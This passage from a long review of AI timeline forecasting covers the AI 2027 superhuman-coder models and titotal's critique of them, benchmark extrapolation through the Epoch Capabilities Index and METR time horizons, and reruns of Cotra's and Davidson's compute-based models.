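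A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps after AI has crossed the ones they listed. People once thought that only a general intelligence could master chess. *Comments on AI 2027* replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously remote from the work in question, but accepted the warning. In the table, only the row for "anything else" allows for gaps nobody has thought of, and FutureSearch's entry there is almost five times Jurkovic's.

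| Median date for a superhuman coder (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All three overall judgements are later than the methods' results. FutureSearch's forecasters explain in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 – Not So Fast* that they added about a year because governments might intervene and leading companies might stumble or might not make a superhuman coder their first priority. The scenario's date of 2027 was at or near the most likely year in the simulations, but every forecaster's overall median was later.

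Lifland revised both methods in May 2025 after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. His medians moved from August 2027 to February 2029 for the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the second. The biggest change was to assume diminishing returns, so that each further step of progress requires doubling the total research effort so far. That alone delayed the first median by 13 months and the second by eight. No new METR measurement required the change.

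### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the forecast and its code. titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. In the formula above, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the total time can never exceed T / α. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, regardless of its starting value or the horizon the milestone requires.

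One reader tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. With Jurkovic's median requirement, the change adds about 36 doublings, which take 13 years on the exponential curve and 15 months on the superexponential one.

Lifland replied in late 2025 that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. His reasons for expecting faster doublings are based on the AI's capability, so the doubling time should depend on the horizon rather than the calendar date. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much earlier on the same curve, where doublings are slower, so the whole curve should shift to later dates.

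This is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond example, but it does not show that 10% is the right reduction. A reduction of 8% would put the infinite horizon at 56 months instead of 45, and 15% would put it at 30. titotal complained that the forecasters had given such an influential number no range of uncertainty, an omission Lifland had corrected in the May revision. Lifland later estimated by intuition how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He concluded that the formula made growth speed up too early, at short horizons, but he kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple.

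He also argued that superexponential growth deserved a higher probability than the 45% he had given it. He repeated METR's argument about infinite horizons and added that planning and error correction transfer better between long projects than specialised knowledge does between short tasks. titotal doubted this because the internet has far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. Neither side had a measurement of how much harder a two-month task is for AI than a one-month task.

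The rest of the critique led to several concessions:

- **AI's effect on research.** titotal ran the model backwards and found that it made AI progress 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The cause was a coding error. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code made algorithmic progress 3.06 times as fast, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic now state that this moved the median by about nine months.
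- **Companies' internal models.** The forecast had cited shorter delays before release as evidence for superexponential growth. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.
- **RE-Bench.** The fitted curve never entered the simulation, which used the forecasters' own ranges. Its ceiling was also a guess, and without that guess titotal's fit had the scores levelling off almost immediately. Lifland defended both the guess and the adjustments but agreed that the step served little purpose, and he left it out of the next model.
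- **The published graph.** The curve that the group had shown beside METR's data did not come from the model, and it contained an error that made the horizon grow too fast in 2025. The group apologised and replaced it.

The group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Their corrections and a few smaller ones moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%, even though the model's basic data had stayed the same.

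They still disagreed about what such a model is good for. titotal drew six curves, each defensible from METR's data, whose dates for reaching Jurkovic's threshold ranged from mid-2026 to never, and concluded that nobody should base life decisions on one of them. The forecasters liked the demonstration but rejected the conclusion. Lifland argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do a lawyer's work, and that a rough explicit model is better than an unstated guess. The forecasters did add a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". For a reader in 2025, the calculation was good evidence that a date in the late 2020s was compatible with METR's trend, but weak evidence for any particular year.

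### Why forecasters preferred the new trends

In 2020 Cotra had found no agreed scale for AI's abilities. By early 2026 she was working at METR and had adopted its scale, which measures tasks by how long humans take to complete them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published on 31 December 2025, makes the fullest case for this approach and introduces the model that replaced the one titotal had criticised. It argues that forecasters now had better evidence than the human brain for how much effective compute advanced AI requires, because they could extrapolate benchmark results. It says that METR's tasks are the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable systems and that extending the trend for at least a few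 years is reasonable, but acknowledges that benchmark trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real work. The new model still includes a compute requirement, now based on METR's trend.

They had also considered other starting points. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave medians of 2047 and 2116 for two similar definitions of human-level AI, and the gap suggested that most respondents had not thought much about the question. Leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But revenue growth rates change often, and nobody knows what level of revenue would mark the arrival of AGI.

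Switching to task length was also easier because forecasters were now dating a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that METR's trend might hold only for coding, but said this was enough because it expected rapid self-improvement to begin once AI could outperform human coders. Cotra's 2020 milestone covered the whole economy, so forecasters could not have dated it directly from any set of programming tasks.

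None of these arguments depends on the brain-based method having failed. The December 2025 statement says it has a surprisingly good record, and Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's late date mainly to her low estimate of algorithmic progress, not to her use of the brain. The advantage of the new trends is that forecasters can check them against each new model within months. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough. The same post warns that METR's tasks might not measure horizons beyond about eight hours. A forecast that relies on a one-month horizon therefore extends both the trend and the measurement scale far beyond anything METR had tested.

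### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough for its writers to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable quantity with the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and calculated its pace, where 100% means it moved as fast as predicted. They estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

Progress lagged furthest behind the scenario on measures including SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for the leading companies. Its annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. As far as Lifland and Kokotajlo could tell, no company had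 done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions had held up, including that agents would be impressive but unreliable and that few people would use them for everyday errands.

The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace if the prediction is taken from a typical simulation that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 66% if it is taken from the faulty graph the group had published. The simulation is the fairer test of the model. The match is still weak evidence about whether growth is superexponential, because exponential and superexponential curves hardly differ at first. With a 4.5-month doubling time, a 15-minute horizon grows in nine months to 60 minutes on the exponential curve and 65 minutes on the superexponential one, a difference far smaller than METR's measurement error.

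AI's effect on the speed of research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Some of the shortfall therefore reflects a mistaken starting value rather than slow progress. The average also depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by averaging within categories first, while counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered the lower range a better guide.

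At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 32 months. AI's rise from automating coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and the number of researchers, Lifland and Kokotajlo put this period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Further data raised the estimate to about 75% of the scenario's pace in July 2026, and in August the forecasters gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. The August figure is not strictly comparable with February's, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the very inaccurate ones for mid-2025 benchmark scores. They also judged that one of the scenario's main events for mid-2026, the Chinese government's consolidation of the country's AI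 projects, had apparently not happened. They calculated that AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace.

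## Extrapolating scores on other benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of problems a model solves, but not how long those problems take humans. Forecasters have also tried to extrapolate these percentages, partly to check whether METR's trend appears on other kinds of tasks.

### Why a single benchmark forecasts poorly

Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They stay near zero while almost every problem is too hard, climb quickly once models can solve a typical problem, and flatten when only the hardest problems remain. If ability rises in equal steps, the score might go from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The same step adds 23 points in the middle and only 7 at either end.

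Scores on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, rose from near zero to near perfect in little more than a year. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the research-level section, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

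Neither end of that record was much use for forecasting. The test is so small that 5% is two or three correct answers. A straight line through the two scores passes 100% within two weeks of the second. The software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's comparison with other models, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 both score 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scores 73.2%. These percentages match 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41, and Astra's matches 40, so a better model could solve only one more problem.

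Scores start near zero again on the harder tests that follow. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave each AI system a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%). The other four systems solved none, so their scores don't show which of them came closest.

### Predicting scores from compute and from other scores

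Three earlier studies tried to predict models' benchmark scores. David Owen of Epoch AI, in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), related scores to training compute across five orders of magnitude. He used smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. His predictions missed by about 6 percentage points for the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks.

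Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used published scores for about 100 models. They found that a few underlying numbers per model explain most of the differences in scores across standard benchmarks, and that these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of compute within a model family. They could closely predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from ordinary test results and the performance of weaker models.

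Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on past data from 38 models. For their own forecast, they used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, a chess-style score based on head-to-head comparisons, and then used the rating to predict benchmark scores. They expected the best agents to solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% in November 2025. The forecast was slightly too high, although they had warned that it might be too low because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. It was still much closer than the *AI 2027* forecast of 85% by mid-2025.

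These results favour averages over single tests and suggest that one number can capture much of what a model can do. But to measure a trend over several years, a forecaster also needs to compare models that never took the same test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to make that comparison. It gives each model one number for ability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, and it estimates them all together from the equation:

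score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithms of the time horizon and the task length in place of C and D. However, Epoch AI has to infer a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores.

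Take three models and two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

On the old test, A's score of 27% puts it one unit below the test's difficulty and B's score of 88% puts it two units above, so B is three units ahead of A. On the new test, B is two units below the test's difficulty and C is level with it, so C is two units ahead of B and five ahead of A. The equation predicts that C would score about 98% on the old test.

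Model B is the only link between A and C in this example. If B's developer had trained it specifically for the old test, C's lead over A would look too large. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers optimise for some benchmarks, and requires at least four results for each model so that no single test decides a score. GPT-5 mini is a real example of such a link. At its medium setting, it solved 78% of a set of mock competition problems and 19% of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI.

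The equation depends only on differences, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

| Model | Released | ECI | Trend for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
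| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 160 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165–166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

The last column gives values from a straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. The final two rows are a small test of the forecast, and both models scored above the line. Fable 5.2 was six points above it, or about five months ahead, at the top of the 90% range of 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, raise the possibility that AI's contributions to research are speeding up progress, but note that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

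Part of the surprise could also come from the index itself. Epoch AI estimates all the numbers together, so old scores can change when new results arrive. It first gave Astra a score of 166 but had raised it to 169 by November, a difference equal to about eleven weeks of progress on the trend. In the same month, Epoch AI switched to a new statistical method, which changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, describes a weakness at the top of the scale. Under the equation, only a model with infinite ability would score 100%, so Epoch AI has to treat a perfect score as slightly lower. With a slope of 1, treating it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

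### From an index score to a time horizon

An ECI of 174 does not correspond to any particular job, so forecasters convert the index into METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon:

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(ECI gain / 5)

If scores rise by 14 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's rate since 2024. Models without reasoning training gain 6 points a year, and at that rate the horizon doubles every ten months.

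The same rule gives a date for METR's one-month milestone of 167 working hours. GPT-5 had an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 137 minutes. Reaching the milestone takes 6.2 more doublings, or 31 points, which means an ECI of 181, seven points above Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, a model would reach that score around May 2027, or around October if progress falls back to the trend line.

The result is very sensitive to the conversion rate. If the horizon doubles every four points instead of every five, the milestone is at an ECI of 175, and Fable 5.2 has almost reached it. If it doubles every six, the milestone is at 187, and even a forecast that starts from Fable 5.2 doesn't reach it until October 2027. Over 24 points, Fable 5.2's estimated horizon is about 146 hours at four points per doubling and 37 hours at six. METR's longest tasks in 2025 took people about 30 hours, so they are too short to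 show which rate is right.

Some predictions of shorter horizons can be checked. The website AIgazine reports that Epoch AI used the index in December 2025 to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure is 4.9 hours (293 minutes). The next version, Opus 4.6, gained five ECI points, which should have doubled the horizon, and METR's figure rose 2.5-fold to about 12 hours (719 minutes). Errors of this size are tolerable for a single model, since METR's own measurements are typically uncertain by a factor of two.

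The conversion also assumes that a new model has the usual mix of strengths, which Astra did not have. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, when its overall score was 166. METR's tasks are mostly software, and using the software score instead of the overall score would shorten Astra's predicted horizon by about a quarter.

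### Time horizons in other domains

The index cannot show whether METR's trend holds outside software, because the conversion is based on METR's tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) looks for the trend in nine existing benchmarks for which the researchers could estimate how long each task takes people and find published scores for many models.

For some benchmarks, METR had scores on individual tasks or on easy, medium and hard groups, so it could fit the same curve as in its original paper, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. For others it had only an overall percentage, which is not enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its own tasks, where doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure about 1.8-fold, and found the horizon that would produce the observed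 score. For example, if half of a benchmark's tasks take 10 minutes and half take 40, a model that scores 50% overall has a horizon of 20 minutes. On METR's own tasks, horizons estimated this way were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics, programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
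| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | – |

The first row supports METR's original result, since METR's software tasks fall in the middle of the group. No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential. But horizons differ enormously between domains, and how many years one domain lags another depends on the growth rate. A domain with a horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, which is about two years if the horizon doubles every four months and more than nine years if it doubles every 20.

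The driving figure comes from a different kind of data, reports collected by Tesla owners and tracking apps. METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success on a one-hour task. Owners may use the software mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thought that Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the slow trend may describe Tesla better than self-driving as a whole.

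Time horizons are useful only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, so the method failed for videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from that small decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a longer video does not necessarily require more steps of reasoning, and a person can skip through it. METR found a similar problem with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job hardly predicted whether o1 could do it.

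Even the strong domains depend on rough estimates of human times. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 competition problems to calibrate one benchmark. For another, he relied on his memory of preparing for job interviews to estimate 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. METR also warns that people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and that its own set of benchmarks covered almost none of the skills needed in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

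METR did not know whether the domains with short horizons would catch up. Computer use has since improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to one of the benchmarks METR used, but that score cannot be placed on METR's chart without human times for the tasks. The 2025 study supports forecasts of automated coding fairly well. It gives much less support to forecasts of when AI could do almost every job, because that date depends on the slowest domains, which also have the least data.

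### The objection about units

All these forecasts treat a step on some scale as an amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no scale of AI ability has equal units. On a thermometer, going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 30 to 40. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a ten-point gain need not mean the same improvement at every score level.

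Epoch AI says ECI is linear, so in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that this follows from the S-shaped curve Epoch AI chose. Under that curve, going from 88% to 95% on a test takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 73%. If scores instead rose in a straight line between floor and ceiling, the first gain would take less than a third as much extra ability as the second. Epoch AI's researchers had tried such a line, and the two versions fitted the data almost equally well, accounting for 86% and 87% of the variation. Lewis concedes that the broad shape of the chart would be much the same with either version.

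The time horizon has clearer units, but treating minutes as a measure of ability leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes to Opus 4.5's 293, which would make one update a bigger advance than all previous AI progress combined. The same update added five points on the ECI scale. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady improvement in AI would appear as exponential growth in the horizon. On METR's tasks, a doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

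This objection doesn't affect forecasts of when a score will reach a fixed level. If a forecaster draws a straight line to an ECI of 181, stretching part of the scale bends the line, but it still reaches the rescaled equivalent of 181 on the same day. The case for using the line depends on how well it has predicted later models, which can be checked without knowing what a point of ECI represents.

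Arguments that compare the sizes of steps are less reliable, including Aschenbrenner's forecast of a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. On an early version of Epoch AI's index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had been less impressed by it. The dispute between Lifland and titotal over superexponential growth has the same weakness, because no independent unit of difficulty exists for comparing a doubling from one hour with a doubling from one month. There is therefore no special reason to treat constant doubling times as the neutral assumption.

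Lewis also questions the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning around then. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same gain in ability could produce a larger gain in scores. He suspects a similar change within METR's suite, where models moved from tasks lasting seconds to much longer ones. The Epoch AI and METR measures may therefore share a distortion instead of confirming each other. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because Epoch AI's equation is designed to correct for differences in slope and may have done so properly.

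If he is right, a forecaster predicting next year's scores on similar tests should still use the faster trend, because such scores now rise at that rate. But forecasts would be less reliable if they treat 2024 as evidence that AI progress itself can suddenly double in speed, or if they extend the trend to abilities nobody has yet written a test for.

Lewis recommends replacing questions about general ability with narrower ones wherever possible, such as how many security incidents AI causes or what customers will pay for a better model. In November 2026, Epoch AI took up one such question by testing six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

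## What compute estimates still contribute

A trend in benchmark scores continues only as long as developers keep supplying the inputs that drive it, and compute is the best measured of those inputs. Forecasters therefore kept using compute estimates after they stopped using the human brain to estimate how much compute AI needs. Some also re-examined the older models to find out why their forecast dates were so late.

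### Rerunning the old models

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the comparison in a February 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report. It breaks growth in effective compute into its parts:

| Input | Older assumption compared with Epoch AI's data |
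|---|---|
| Spending on chips and data centres | Close |
| Computation per dollar | Close |
| Length of training runs | Left out |
| Physical compute (the product of the three above) | About 2.8-fold a year, against 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold a year, against 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the product of the last two) | 3.6-fold a year, against 10.7-fold |

The assumed 2.8 follows from the other two assumed rates. By Alexander's count, Cotra's model had about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute to cross. Dividing 12 by the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth gives about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 8.3-fold growth and 13 years, so that one input accounts for most of the difference.

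The figure of 3.6 may make the older models look better than they were. The rates in Cotra's central case multiply to growth of only about 2.5 times a year, and Crox put the original settings of Davidson's online model at about 2.5 as well. At that rate, growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes 30 years.

Algorithmic progress was also the main input Cotra had spent the least time on. Her chief source gave a halving time of 16 months, which corresponds to 1.7-fold progress a year, and she chose a slower rate. Measured in orders of magnitude, roughly 30% of her error came from that discount and 70% from the source. Alexander attributes the larger share to the source's use of an easy target, which was to match the score of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one, and advancing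 the best AI systems is a hard task.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 once it contains Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes to the model. The new growth rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which alone moved the date to 2032. He based the lower requirement on a guess that the best systems of late 2024, trained with around 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them would take about six orders of magnitude more compute.

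The agreement with current forecasts is therefore a weaker test of the old models than it looks. Crox replaced the biological basis for the requirement with a judgement about what AI could already do, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. Other updates give similar dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the updated versions of Davidson's model in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE, a later Epoch AI model of the same kind, at 2034 with its median settings.

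### Whether one bad parameter explains the error

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound and that one badly estimated number made the result wrong. He points out that her much-criticised weighting of the six hypotheses hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel out, and a model that keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates. AI progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, as she expected, and has been smooth enough to measure.

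He criticises how the model handled uncertainty, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified the cause by 2022. Cotra used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the price of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress. A range for the rate of algorithmic progress would have shown how strongly the date depended on it.

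Alexander confuses the two meanings of "horizon" in another of his arguments. He says METR's results rule out Cotra's shortest horizon because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon describes a model's training, not its abilities. Her short-horizon hypothesis requires 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. After five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, that was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is still about 80 times too little to test the hypothesis.

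Critics of the retrospective replied that the method itself was at fault. Multiplying five rough guesses, each off by a factor of about two, typically gives a result off by a factor of about five, because some of the errors cancel. This works only if every guess has some connection to the quantity it estimates, and averaging several methods has the same weakness. Most of the computation counted in the evolution hypothesis took place in nematodes' nervous systems, and the critics saw no reason why that should be informative about training an AI. They took the hypothesis's inclusion as a sign that the process behind the others was unreliable too. Alexander himself allows that the errors may have cancelled by luck.

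The two sides also disagree about whether a new approach to AI has made Cotra's calculations irrelevant since 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had criticised her report partly because he expected this to happen. Alexander thinks it had not happened by early 2026. The critics say that training models to reason was such an approach, since GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 without the hundredfold increase in compute that separated earlier generations. Cotra's defenders answer that reasoning gave a large one-time gain, and that ever longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people.

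Yudkowsky had also argued that the forecast date should be earlier than the 2050s whichever approach succeeded, because if deep learning was going to take that long, researchers would probably find something better first. Alexander grants that this was right.

Kokotajlo's experience with the model shows both its use and its weakness. Years before the retrospective, he replaced the values in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition determines the date. Kokotajlo replied that the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be right, since the spreadsheet showed him which quantities the date depended on, but someone still had to estimate them. In 2020 there was little data on the most important one.

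### Compute inside the AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which replaced the *AI 2027* forecast, kept the structure of Davidson's model but took its compute requirement from METR's trend.

The forecasters estimate how much effective compute developers had at each point on that trend, which relates the time horizon to effective compute. They then extend that relation to the horizon they think an Automated Coder (AC) would have, and take the effective compute at that horizon as the requirement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters use the time horizon only to estimate the compute requirement, so they could use one of Cotra's brain-based figures instead and leave the rest of the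 model unchanged.

The rest of the model estimates when the leading company will have that much effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × S

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

S is software efficiency, the combined effect of all algorithmic progress. β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each time S doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^β to keep software improving at the same rate. Experiment throughput is how fast the company can run experiments, which depends on its coding labour and the compute it sets aside for them. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. The forecasters assume a researcher in the top 0.1% gets about 3.7 times as much as a typical researcher from the same experiments.

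AI enters the calculation through coding labour. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, reaching 100% at the AC requirement. The forecasters also fit the curve to their estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding. Extra work on one task can make up only slightly for missing work on another, so the tasks AI cannot yet do slow the whole project.

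Even a huge increase in coding labour has a limited effect on research. In the model's default settings, useful output rises only with the square root of the number of coders working in parallel, and fast coding does not fully make up for scarce compute. If coding and compute carry equal weight in experiment throughput, ten times as much coding labour makes experiments about 1.7 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes them about 4.5 times as fast. Lifland had estimated an 8.5-fold speedup in algorithmic progress for *AI 2027*.

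With median settings, the old model put a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than AC, in 2027 or 2028, while the new one put it in 2032. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the difference to smaller research speedups before full automation, and says that the improved modelling changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence from 2025 did. The new model also allows for slower growth in compute and staff as companies run into limits on chips, electricity, money and recruitment.

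Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for AC. He set his own forecast later, at mid-2032 (80% range 2027 to 2085), mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, and in early 2026 he moved it to mid-2028.

After AC, progress depends mainly on research taste, because a company with unlimited coding labour still has limited compute for experiments. In the fastest scenario, AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of effective compute takes less time than the one before, even without more chips. Under Lifland's settings, this outcome has a 38% chance. The forecasters trust this part of the model less than the part before AC, because nobody has observed such a process and their measure of taste comes from human researchers.

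The older dispute over superexponential growth remains open in the model, which has a setting for whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. If every doubling takes the same amount and the other settings stay at their defaults, AC arrives in 2042. Varying this setting alone across the range the forecasters consider plausible can move the date anywhere from 2028 to 2049. Because the forecast depends on compute, it responds sensibly to changes in investment, but the amount of compute required is still very uncertain.

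### What slower growth in compute would do

Forecasters who extend a line fitted to release dates assume that the coming years will resemble the past ones, while a model based on effective compute lets them use a different growth rate for each year. Suppose one doubling of the time horizon takes a third of an OOM of effective compute. A doubling then takes four months if effective compute grows by one OOM a year, and eight months if growth falls to half an OOM a year.

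Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown would matter. They assumed that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute used for experiments. Once progress has settled into a steady pace, these assumptions give:

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

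growth of algorithms = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. λ describes how much additional experiments speed up research, and β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, the two equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ / β) × growth of total compute

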